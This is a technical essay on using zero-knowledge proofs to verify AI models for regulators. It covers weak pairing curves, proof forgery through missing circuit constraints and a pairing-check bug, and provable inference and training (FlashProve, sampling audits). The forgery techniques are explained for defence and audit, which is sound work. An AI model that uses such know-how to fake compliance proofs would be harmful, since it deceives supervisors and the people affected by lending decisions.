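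A supervisor has good reason to reject BN254 even if the rumours are false. Coinlive reported in December 2025 that the Ethereum Foundation had made 128 bits of security a non-negotiable standard for proofs on Ethereum's main chain. At 78 bits, BN254 falls short by a factor of 2⁵⁰. An attacker with a thousand of those clusters would finish in under ten years, and a compliance record may need to stay convincing for longer.

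A successful attack would also affect far more than one lender. Most of the work in the best-known method depends only on the curve, so an attacker who had done it once could recover the secrets of other setups on that curve with little extra computation. It would not matter that the participants were honest, because the attacker would be calculating the numbers they had deleted. More than 1,100 people contributed to Tornado Cash's ceremony in 2020, and its users were still advised to withdraw.

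### What the AI companies have disclosed

The foundation's warning came at the end of a week of announcements that gave few details. On 2 December, three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

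Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, suggested an explanation that would fit both. Without having been told what the companies found, it assumed a large advance, requiring no quantum computer, against at least one widely used system. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) reports that Mozilla's cryptographers thought this might pose an "immediate but narrow threat", with well-equipped states attacking valuable targets. It is unclear whether a supervisor's proofs about a bank's model would be valuable enough to attack.

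In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the government had been referring to the two companies' work. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

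All the more specific claims come from unnamed sources. On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that the weakness concerns elliptic curves, and one of its sources said that only a weaker version appeared to be exposed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026), Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November, so these were not quite two separate discoveries. Stone notes that the *Times* could not establish how severe the weakness is and that nobody has identified the curves. BN254 may be the "weaker version", and the timing of the foundation's warning makes this seem plausible, but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed it.

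### Signatures on manifests

Signatures on model manifests usually depend on elliptic curves too, though not the ones Groth16 uses. Sigstore's keyless signing creates its temporary keys on the curve P-256 by default. Google announced on 3 December, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256. Google gave no reason beyond "increased urgency". According to Hurst's *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026), the NSA's advice accepts the larger curves P-384 and P-521 for the time being but leaves out P-256.

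Chrome's rule applies only to certificate authorities that issue certificates for public websites (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*), so it will not invalidate any model signatures. But if someone learned to recover private keys on P-256, they could sign an altered model in the lender's name.

Keyless signing would limit the damage. If an attacker needed a month to calculate a private key, the certificate would have expired by then, and the public log would show that the new signature came too late. However, the keys of the certificate authority and the log last much longer, and an attacker who recovered those could issue themselves a certificate and backdate the log entry. If a lender signs with a fixed key instead, an attacker needs only that key to forge a signature.

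The hashes in a manifest don't depend on elliptic curves, so a supervisor who recorded the hash of the lender's manifest can still recognise the model, whatever happens to the signature. The lender can protect its older manifests by signing them again with a post-quantum method while people still trust the old signatures. If it uses a fixed key, it can switch to P-384 as a stopgap, since the OMS library accepts that curve.

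| Curve | Typical use | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BN254 | Groth16 proofs on Ethereum | The Ethereum Foundation advises treating it as insecure |
| BLS12-381 | Signatures of Ethereum's validators, other Groth16 proofs | Buterin no longer considers it comfortably safe, citing unverified rumours |
| P-256 | Website certificates, Sigstore's temporary keys | Chrome will reject certificate authorities that use it |
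| P-384 and P-521 | Certificates and signatures | The NSA accepts them for now |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets | No AI company or agency has called it affected |

### Choosing a replacement

The easiest replacement for BN254 is BLS12-381, which its designers chose in response to the 2016 attack. The lender can keep Groth16, with only slightly longer proofs. But the new curve uses a different prime, so the lender has to recompile its circuit and the participants have to hold a new ceremony.

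A system that moves from BN254 to BLS12-381 may soon have to move again. Halvorsen quotes Buterin's view that BLS12-381 is "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". That judgement rests on rumours, and no published result supports it. Still, BLS12-381 has a pairing, so it is exposed to the same kind of attack as BN254, though the attack would take more computation. Switching from Groth16 to PLONK on the same curve would not help, because an attacker who recovered the secret from PLONK's universal setup could forge proofs for every circuit.

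Hash-based proofs need neither the elliptic curve nor the secret setup, and their larger size is acceptable for a supervisor. Their security is still being strengthened after conjectures were disproved in 2025. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) described the Ethereum Foundation's shift in focus from speed to security. The Foundation's target for May 2026 was only 100 bits of security, with the full 128 due by the end of that year.

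A supervisor who asks for hash-based proofs should check that the lender doesn't compress them with a final Groth16 proof on BN254. If the lender does, the supervisor would see only the Groth16 proof, and a forger can make one without making the hash-based proof.

A weak hash function inside the circuit can also make a proof untrustworthy. Designers often choose Poseidon over SHA-256 because it needs fewer constraints. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash Its Roadmap No* (2026), foundation researcher Justin Drake announced in August 2026 that the foundation was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum's main chain in favour of SHA or BLAKE, which are older hash functions. Nobody has published a practical attack on Poseidon at full strength. If someone found a way to make two inputs with the same Poseidon hash, a lender might be able to prepare a compliant and a non-compliant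 model with the same commitment. The lender could then produce sound proofs about the compliant model and still open the commitment to the other. Using SHA-256 as a precaution adds little proving work for a model with four weights, but for millions of weights the extra constraints could account for most of the work.

No replacement is certain to last, so the supervisor should plan for having to change again. Otto (2026) argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the week's events have made this kind of agility the real measure of readiness. For compliance proofs, it means keeping the policy in a form that engineers can compile for another proof system, and labelling every proof with the system, curve and key used.

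### Missing constraints

A proof system guarantees only that the prover knows values that satisfy the circuit's constraints. If the programmer leaves out a necessary constraint, a dishonest lender can produce a valid proof of a false claim even if the setup and the curve are secure.

To enforce the rule that w₄ must lie between −4 and 3 thousandths, the circuit checks that w₄ + 4 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and that each b is 0 or 1. If the programmer forgets to check that b₂ is 0 or 1, a lender with w₄ = 500 can choose b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 126, because 4 × 126 = 504. All the remaining constraints hold, so the lender gets a valid proof that a postcode weight of half a point is negligible.

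Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a missing constraint, because honest lenders' proofs pass with or without it. A reviewer has to look for false values that the circuit accepts. A surplus constraint is easier to find because it makes honest proofs fail.

The language Circom makes it easy to omit a constraint by mistake, because one symbol calculates a value and another both calculates it and adds the constraint. In 2019 Tornado Cash's developers found that a hash function in their circuit calculated its output without constraining it. Anyone could therefore have claimed deposits they had never made. The developers used the flaw themselves to move users' money to safety before someone else could take it.

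Besides reviewing the source code, the supervisor should compile it independently and confirm that the ceremony's keys belong to the resulting circuit. Otherwise the lender could publish a correct circuit but use keys for one with a gap.

### Mistakes in the code that checks proofs

The program that checks a proof can also be wrong. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical bug in OpenVM, a system that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. The bug, CVE-2026-46669, was in a library that such programs use to check pairings, not in OpenVM's own proof system.

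Calculating a pairing inside a proof takes a lot of computation, so OpenVM's library used a shortcut. Two intermediate results can represent the same pairing if they differ only by an allowed kind of factor. The library let the prover supply a factor and checked that it made the results match, but did not check that the factor was of the allowed kind. A dishonest prover could therefore make any false pairing equation pass by supplying whatever factor linked the two results, just as 3 links 2 and 6.

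This flaw would matter to a supervisor of 200 lenders that wanted one summary proof instead of 200. An intermediary could produce one by running the Groth16 checker inside OpenVM and proving that all 200 proofs had passed. With the faulty library, the summary proof would have been valid even if some or all of the 200 were forgeries.

OpenVM fixed the bug in version 1.6.0. Chaliasos and Pham of zkSecurity found it with the company's AI auditor, in a scan that took more than nine and a half hours. Earlier scans with general-purpose language models had labelled several findings critical or high, but none was exploitable. Attackers can run such scans too, so publishing an unreviewed circuit is riskier than it used to be.

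Mistakes can also make two correct-looking checkers disagree. *CVE-2025-30147* (Sanso, 2025) describes an error in how Besu, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network, checked points on a curve, which meant Besu could reach a different verdict from other Ethereum programs on the same data. A supervisor can look for such mistakes by running two independently written checkers and investigating whenever they disagree, though this won't catch a mistake that both share. Mathematically verifying the checker's code, as was done for the neural-network proof system FlashProve, gives stronger assurance, but it doesn't cover the circuit or the curve.

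### What happens to old proofs

A broken curve, like a future quantum computer, would mean that old proofs count as evidence only if somebody can show when they were made. A Groth16 proof contains no date, so if the lender presents one in 2028 and says it dates from 2024, the supervisor has to assume it might be new.

The evidence for the proof's date must not depend on the broken curve either, because a signed timestamp is of little use if an attacker can forge the signature. A hash of the proof in a public log is better, if several organisations have kept their own copies.

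It is harder to say how old a proof must be to be trusted. Anthropic reportedly found the weakness in October 2026, but somebody else may have found it years earlier and kept quiet. Nobody knows whether the rumoured attack on BN254 exists, let alone since when. For important findings, a careful supervisor would therefore ask the lender to prove the same statement again with a different system rather than choose a cut-off date. The lender can do this if it still has the weights and the random number from its commitment. If it made the commitment with SHA-256, the new proof can refer to the original value, so the supervisor knows that the lender has not substituted another model. A commitment built on a broken curve would not give that certainty.

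Someone who breaks BN254 in ten years can recover the setup secrets and forge new proofs, which undermines the supervisor's evidence. But the old proofs will still reveal nothing about which weights the lender used, because Groth16's zero-knowledge is perfect when the setup is honest.

Encryption offers no such protection. If the lender sent its weights to an auditor over a connection whose keys relied on a weak curve, an eavesdropper who stored the traffic could decrypt it later. But the guarantee for proofs depends on the lender having checked the setup's keys, since malformed keys could make proofs leak information.

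## Proving what a neural network computed, and how it was trained

The lender's weighted sum takes four multiplications per applicant, which any proof system can handle. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model published by Meta, takes about 17 billion to process one token (a word or part of a word). A proof of inference has to account for all of them, and a proof of training has to account for even more for each token in the training data.

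### Too large for one circuit

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications. In Groth16, the additions need no extra constraints, but each product of a secret weight and a secret intermediate value needs one. Proving one Maverick token therefore takes about 17 billion constraints.

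By Groth's formulas, the public keys for a circuit of that size would take up about 2.7 terabytes. On BN254, the standard fast method for finding the quotient polynomial works only up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) constraints, so the prover would have to split the token's computation into more than 60 circuits. The prover would also need several point multiplications per constraint. Even with the best shortcuts, each takes at least a hundred multiplications of 77-digit numbers, while the model multiplies numbers of a few digits.

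Activation functions, which the network applies after each set of weighted sums, cause a different problem. They are not polynomials, so no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate them exactly. Calculating ReLU requires checking whether a number is negative. A Groth16 circuit can do this by splitting the number into bits, which takes about 17 constraints for a 16-bit number. Softmax, which language models use to turn scores into proportions, requires exponentials and a division.

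Groth16 works for small networks. In 2023, Nojan Sheybani and colleagues presented an early example, ZKROWNN, which lets a company prove that it owns a model someone else has copied. The company trains the model so that a watermark appears in its internal values when it processes certain secret inputs. The circuit runs the network on those inputs, extracts the watermark and compares it with the owner's. The model is public and the watermark is the witness, because anyone who knew the secret inputs could try to remove the watermark. Checking a proof took less than a second, but the networks were small image classifiers. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 512 neurons needs about 400,000 multiplications per image, which fits easily into one circuit.

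Later systems stopped using a single Groth16 circuit. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) compares several of them. ZKML, which translates a network into a circuit for a relative of PLONK, took about an hour to prove one run of a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, which uses sum-check and lookup methods, took less than 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, 160 times as many.

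### Turning the network into whole numbers

These methods all require the prover to first quantise the network, scaling and rounding its numbers as the lender did with its four weights. Companies already quantise large models to save memory, often to 4 bits per weight, which allows sixteen different values. These models usually store their weights as small whole numbers but still calculate with decimals. For a proof, the prover must also turn every intermediate result into a whole number and set a rule for each rounding.

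The whole-number version is a slightly different model. It usually picks the same next token as the original, but it may pick a different one when two candidates score almost the same. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, one difference can change the rest of the reply. If a provider serves the original but proves the whole-number version, some genuine replies will therefore fail the check. The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version. Even then, a statement about a range of inputs needs Azkaban's stricter treatment of rounding.

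### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Checking a product of two matrices takes much less work than calculating it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple method in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that

- A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4),
- times B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8),
- equals C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 10), and multiplies B by it to get (65, 87). It multiplies A by that result and gets (239, 543). Multiplying C by (1, 10) also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

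The prover must fix C before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose a wrong C that passes. This is awkward in Groth16, where the prover commits to all its values in a single step. The circuit would have to derive the random numbers by hashing the matrices, which takes many constraints.

The verifier in Freivalds' method also has to read the matrices, so the method can't be used when the weights are secret. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, removes this need. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single product.

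Suppose the lender has committed to the weights 3, 2, 1 and 0, an applicant's data are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the lender claims a score of 28. The lender numbers the four positions with two binary digits, a and b, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial W = 3 − 2a − b gives the right weight at each position, and X = 4 + 2a + b gives the right input. (Most lists of four numbers would also need a term in ab.) The lender is therefore claiming that W × X adds up to 28 over the four positions.

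1. The lender adds up W × X over both values of b and sends the result, 22 − 8a − 8a². The supervisor checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 22 and 6, add up to 28.
2. The supervisor picks a random a, say 5. There the polynomial equals −218, which becomes the new claim.
3. The lender sets a = 5 and sends W × X as a polynomial in b, which is −98 − 21b − b². The supervisor checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are −98 and −120, add up to −218.
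4. The supervisor picks a random b, say 3. There the polynomial equals −170. At a = 5 and b = 3, W is −10 and X is 17, and their product is indeed −170.

If the lender claimed a score of 30, it would have to send a false polynomial in the first step, because the true one adds up to 28. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false one would almost certainly give a wrong value at the supervisor's random point a. The lender would then have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last step would expose it.

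The supervisor needs only one number that depends on the weights, −10, which the lender reveals with a short proof that it is consistent with the commitment. The supervisor can calculate X from the applicant's data. In the deeper layers of a neural network, X describes the previous layer's output, so the value of X becomes a claim about that layer. The protocol therefore works backwards from the output to the input.

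Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 17 billion products takes 34 rounds. The prover must still process every product, but each needs only a few ordinary multiplications instead of work with elliptic-curve points. In practice the two parties don't exchange messages in each round. The prover instead computes each random number by hashing the proof so far, so it can't predict the number before fixing the values that come before it. The polynomials would reveal something about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers.

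### Looking up ReLU and softmax

Newer systems use tables for the activation functions. A small table for ReLU might list the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The prover then shows that each ReLU input and its output form a pair in the table, without revealing which pair.

Suppose the network applies ReLU to −1, 2 and 2, giving the input-output pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 2). The prover first commits to these pairs and to how often each row of the table occurs, here 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2 times. It then receives a random number, say 10, and combines each pair into one number, the input plus ten times the output. The network's pairs become −1, 22 and 22, and the table's rows become −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. At a second random number r, the sum of 1/(r − v) over the network's values v must equal the same sum over the table's values, with each row's term multiplied by its count. Here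 both sides are 1/(r + 1) + 2/(r − 22).

If the prover claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the pair would become 9. No row of the table equals 9, so no choice of counts would produce the term 1/(r − 9), and the two sides would differ at nearly every r. A table for 16-bit numbers has 65,536 rows, but the prover needs only one table even if the network uses ReLU millions of times, and each use adds one short term to the sum.

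Softmax takes several steps. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0.

1. The prover subtracts the highest score from all three, leaving 0, −1 and −2. This doesn't affect the proportions, and it keeps the exponentials between 0 and 1.
2. It looks up the exponentials. At a scale of 1,000 they are 1,000, 368 and 135.
3. It adds them up to get 1,503.
4. It divides each by the total. For the first token it supplies the quotient 665 and the remainder 505, and the proof shows that 665 × 1,503 + 505 = 1,000 × 1,000 and that the remainder is less than 1,503.

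The proportions are 665, 244 and 89, which add up to 998 because of rounding. A more precise score would need a longer table, but the prover can split that table in two, since e^−1.234 equals e^−1.2 × e^−0.034. Two tables of 100 rows each then cover all 10,000 values from 0 to 9.999.

zkLLM brought these ideas together in 2024, with sum-check for the matrix products, a lookup method for other operations and a special procedure for the part of a language model that contains softmax. The documentation of *DeepProve*, a more recent system with the same ingredients, claims to be orders of magnitude faster than circuit-based methods. It also claims that proving time grows more slowly than the model. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, that can't be literally true, because the prover has to use each weight at least once.

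### Compressing a large proof

Sum-check proofs are often hash-based and take up megabytes. If that is too long, the prover can make a Groth16 proof that the long proof passes its check:

1. An engineer writes the long proof's checking procedure as a Groth16 circuit. Its public inputs are the commitment to the weights and the hashes of the model's input and output.
2. The prover makes the long proof as usual and uses it as the witness for this circuit.
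3. It makes a Groth16 proof and throws the long proof away. The verifier receives only the three points.

The Groth16 proof hides its witness, so the long proof doesn't have to be zero-knowledge itself, which makes it easier to produce.

Checking a hash-based proof consists largely of hashing, which takes many constraints. With an ordinary hash function such as BLAKE2, a circuit needs about 20,000 constraints for every 64 bytes. Hashing all of a 19-megabyte proof once would take nearly six billion constraints, more than 20 times what fits on BN254. Developers therefore usually shrink the proof in stages. They first prove the check in another hash-based system, often with a hash function like Poseidon that takes fewer constraints, and use Groth16 only for the last and smallest stage.

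A supervisor who can receive 19 megabytes does not need that last stage, or the trusted setup and elliptic curve that come with it.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes proofs of inference for large language models. Anthropic had already publicly committed to building such a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The workshop's participants thought proving which version of a model is running was feasible and commercially useful.

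Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text in transit. The team, which included researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download.

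In *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, the Chinese journalist 孙 (2026) describes how Anthropic's provable inference system works. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA. It then answers requests at normal speed and keeps a record of them. Later, separate hardware repeats each calculation and records every matrix product, rounding and activation function. The hardware uses this second record to prove that the calculation used the committed weights and followed the agreed rules. The user checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

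杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that FlashProve uses the hash function BLAKE2 and about 2,000 sum-check protocols for each proof. Because it is hash-based, it doesn't need a trusted setup, and a weakness in elliptic curves would not affect it. It targets 128 bits of security.

Three design choices make it fast enough for such a large model:

- Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and a part called the router picks one of them for each token, alongside one expert that every token uses. FlashProve proves only the work of the experts that ran. It also proves that the router picked the right one, without revealing which.
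- The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, but the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the chip piece by piece.
- It proves many requests together, so that they can share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. One request on its own takes about 58 seconds, but 24 together take only 223 seconds.

### What a million tokens would cost

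One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second when working on 24 requests at a time, so a million tokens take about 9,100 seconds, or 2.5 hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, proving a million tokens costs about $7.60. The table gives the corresponding figures for proof size and checking, using measurements from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

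| | One request of 1,024 tokens | A million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Proving, on one H100 | 9.3 seconds (in a batch of 24) | 2.5 hours |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 18.3 GB |
| Checking, with 24 threads working on each proof | 17 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| Checking, with each of 24 threads working on its own proof | 21 seconds | About 14 minutes, if the threads don't slow each other down |

The last two rows differ so much because extra threads barely speed up a single check. A supervisor with many proofs should therefore check them in parallel. The commitment adds almost nothing per request because it covers about 16 million requests. Each user also has to make a one-time download of about 6.5 megabytes.

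The speed of 110 tokens a second counts the user's prompt as well as the reply. The main test checked only one output token per request. When the team checked every reply token instead, proving took no longer, but the speed was about 39 tokens a second if only reply tokens are counted. At that rate, proving a million reply tokens would take about seven hours.

Larger batches hardly help. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens a second when handling 64 requests at a time, but the developers call this setting unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

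### Seventy-two times what?

According to Anthropic's measurements, proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times when compared with the model's fastest operation. These ratios depend heavily on what counts as running the model.

For comparison, the team ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They measured only prefill, the stage in which a model processes a text all at once. Writing a reply takes more GPU time per token because the model produces tokens one at a time. FlashProve avoids this slowdown because the whole reply already exists when proving starts. For a service that writes long replies, the true ratio is therefore probably lower than 72.

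The comparison also used different versions of the model. vLLM used 8-bit floating-point numbers, while FlashProve proved a whole-number version of 4-bit weights. A provider with faster serving software would see a higher ratio. The figures show that proving costs tens of times as much as serving, but a provider could not use them to set a price.

The comparison with earlier work is weaker still, because the earlier system, VerInf, ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a much less powerful chip, and proved a somewhat different task. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, mentions that the only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, which would make FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster. Proof sizes are easier to compare because they don't depend on hardware speed. VerInf's proof took up 93.6 gigabytes, about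 5,000 times as much as FlashProve's, and checking it took 17.7 hours.

Even with the most favourable baseline, few providers would prove every reply. Proving a random 1% of replies would still add 72 to 94% to a provider's GPU time.

### What the Lean proofs cover

By 杨's account, Anthropic's model Claude did most of the writing, programming and testing for FlashProve and produced a 114-page paper on the protocol. People can't easily review that much cryptographic code, so the team had the main security claims proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean files make up 95% of the repository.

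FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. A Lean proof shows that the slow one accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two programs agreed on every proof the team tried.

Pogorelec notes that the system has three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether the definitions describe what the developers intended. If the Lean definition of softmax left out a step, the theorem would be true of the wrong model. Someone has to compare the definitions with the paper, and Anthropic has published a visual tool to help.

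The test results can't rule out a dangerous difference between the two checkers either. A forger would look for an unusual input on which the C++ program makes a mistake, and the test proofs are unlikely to include one. A supervisor can protect itself by also running the Lean checker, at least for important findings.

No part of the program that makes the proofs has been formally verified. This matters more to the provider than to the supervisor, because a mistake in the program can't make a correct checker accept a false statement. If the program masked the weights with predictable random numbers, for example, its proofs would pass every check and still leak information.

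### Limits of the prototype

FlashProve limits each request to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, which is less than two pages of text. Anthropic suggests that a provider could prove that its model had used at least a million tokens to look for flaws in a software update and found none. At FlashProve's speed, that proof would take only 2.5 hours, but the model would have to split the search into almost a thousand separate requests. In a realistic search, it would need to consider large amounts of code at once.

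FlashProve keeps a model's weights secret but not its architecture. Meta has published Maverick's architecture, but to use FlashProve, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose details that they currently keep secret.

In the main test, the proof shows that a token had the highest score. Chat services often choose at random among several likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers. To prove such a reply, the provider would have to fix the random numbers beforehand and include them in the statement it proves. Otherwise it could try many random numbers and pick the reply it liked best.

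Because the proof comes after the reply, it can't prevent harm. If an attacker has altered a reply, the user may act on it before the check fails, and any information leaked in a reply stays leaked. The lender could reasonably wait a minute for a proof before telling an applicant its decision, but people chatting with a model wouldn't wait that long.

Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, writes that neither Anthropic nor any other company plans to use FlashProve in its services.

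### What a proof of training shows

A proof of training shows that running a particular procedure on a particular dataset produced a model's final weights. The public part of the statement consists of a description of the procedure and commitments to the training data and the final weights.

Training makes many small corrections to a model's weights. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and the training data pair the input 3 with the right answer 9. The model predicts 2 × 3 = 6, so its error is −3. The usual rule multiplies the error by twice the input, which gives −18, and subtracts a small fraction of the result from the weight. If the fraction is 0.01, the new weight is 2.18. A proof has to show that every step followed the rule and started from the weight that the previous step produced. For a large model, one step changes billions of weights and takes about three times as much calculation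 as running the model on the same data.

Most models start training from random weights and see the data in random order. If the lender can choose the random numbers, it can train a thousand models on the same data and prove the training of only the one that treats rural applicants worst. The lender and the supervisor can prevent this by generating the random numbers jointly, as they would for a test set.

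Garg and colleagues ran the first experiments of a realistic size in 2023. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, a summary by team member Policharla (2024), lists three things a company could prove with their method: that its data have certain statistical properties, that the model came from training on those data, and that it used that model to answer all customers. The team thought zkSNARKs would take too much computation, so it used a method called MPC-in-the-head. In this method, the prover imagines several parties who each hold a share of the secret data and train the model together. The prover commits to a record of what each party did, and the verifier asks to see all the records but one. The data stay secret because one share is missing, but a prover who cheated must have falsified a record and risks being caught. Repeating the process makes it almost certain that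 a cheating prover will be caught.

Proofs of this kind normally grow with the length of the calculation. The team compressed the part that deals with the training data, and the proof ended up at less than a tenth of the size of the data. For a dataset of four gigabytes and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by one simple function, proving took about 4,000 times as long as training. (The group's figures for 250,000 records work out at 1,200 to 1,800 times.)

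Researchers have since moved on to neural networks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite zkDL, which proves training steps for image networks with tens of millions of parameters, and VeriLoRA, which handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA covers only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each step takes about 250 seconds to prove, so proving a modest run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. That is a realistic wait for a bank that has adapted an existing model and wants to show its supervisor how it did so.

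### A plan for the largest training runs

Proving how one of the largest models was trained from scratch would still cost far too much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that proving costs about 500,000 times as much as training, which would be $50 trillion for a $100 million training run. FlashProve suggests that this estimate is out of date. If its ratio of less than 100 for inference also held for training, the proof would cost up to $10 billion. Nobody has shown that it does, and training needs higher numerical precision than inference.

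Precision also matters because GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which keep only a few digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common format BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because BF16 can't represent 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. A proof that used whole-number arithmetic would describe a different training run from the one that took place, and the difference would grow over millions of steps.

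In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way around both problems. An auditor would check a random sample of the steps instead of the whole run:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the model's design, the training data and the initial weights.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of important intermediate results in every layer at every step.
3. A device belonging to the auditor records hashes of the data that the company's computers send each other. Without this independent evidence, the company could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened.
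4. The auditor picks steps at random, after the company can no longer change its record.
5. The company repeats those steps and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the published hashes.

The proof would reproduce the GPU's floating-point arithmetic exactly. This requires the company to make its GPUs add numbers in the same order every time, which slows training by 1.6 to 8.2%. Hashing the intermediate results slows it by another 0.5 to 1.5%. The company also has to store old weights so that it can repeat a step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. The estimated total increase in training cost is 2 to 10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, not including the cost of making the proofs.

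Sampling is effective against a company that often departs from the declared procedure. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 300 random steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the company cheats only once in a million steps, for instance by swapping in different weights, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of hitting that step. The paper refers to the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a long proof by reading a few random places, provided the prover first rewrites the proof in a form that spreads every error over the whole text. A plain record of training steps doesn't have this property, so the scheme needs another check that connects each step to the next.

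The paper estimates that a proof of concept ready for use would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. This is optimistic, because the paper lists 13 unsolved problems and its figures for the complete system are targets, not measurements. The first version would also exclude mixture-of-experts models, such as Maverick, as well as reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. The paper acknowledges that mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning are becoming more important for the most capable models. By 2029, a system that excludes them might not cover any model that a regulator is worried about.

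### Lawful data and honest labels

A proof of training ties a model's weights to a particular hash of the training data, but it does not show where the data came from. A pirated copy of a novel has the same hash as a licensed copy if the text is the same, so no calculation on the file can show whether the company had permission to use it. Nor can a calculation on medical records show whether the patients consented to the hospital sharing them.

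Wrong labels are just as hard to detect. Suppose the lender's training data includes 1,000 past loans to rural borrowers, 80 of whom defaulted. Before it commits to the data, the lender changes the records of another 100 rural borrowers from "repaid" to "defaulted". The default rate for rural borrowers rises from 8% to 18%, and the model learns to rate similar applicants as riskier. The lender can then prove truthfully that it trained the model on the committed records with an approved procedure. It could get a similar result by instead leaving out rural borrowers who repaid.

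Proving statistical properties of the data helps only if the supervisor knows the true figures. In the example, a proof that 18% of rural borrowers defaulted would look suspicious only to a supervisor who has seen other lenders' figures.

Signatures from outside the company are more useful than its own. If a credit bureau signs every loan record when the loan ends, the circuit can check that each record in the training data carries a valid signature, so the lender can't change "repaid" to "defaulted". To stop the lender from leaving records out, the bureau would also have to sign the total number of loans or a Merkle root of the complete list. A publisher could sign a licence that lists the hashes of its books. The supervisor still has to trust the bureau, which may have the facts wrong, or the publisher, which may not own the rights it claims to license.

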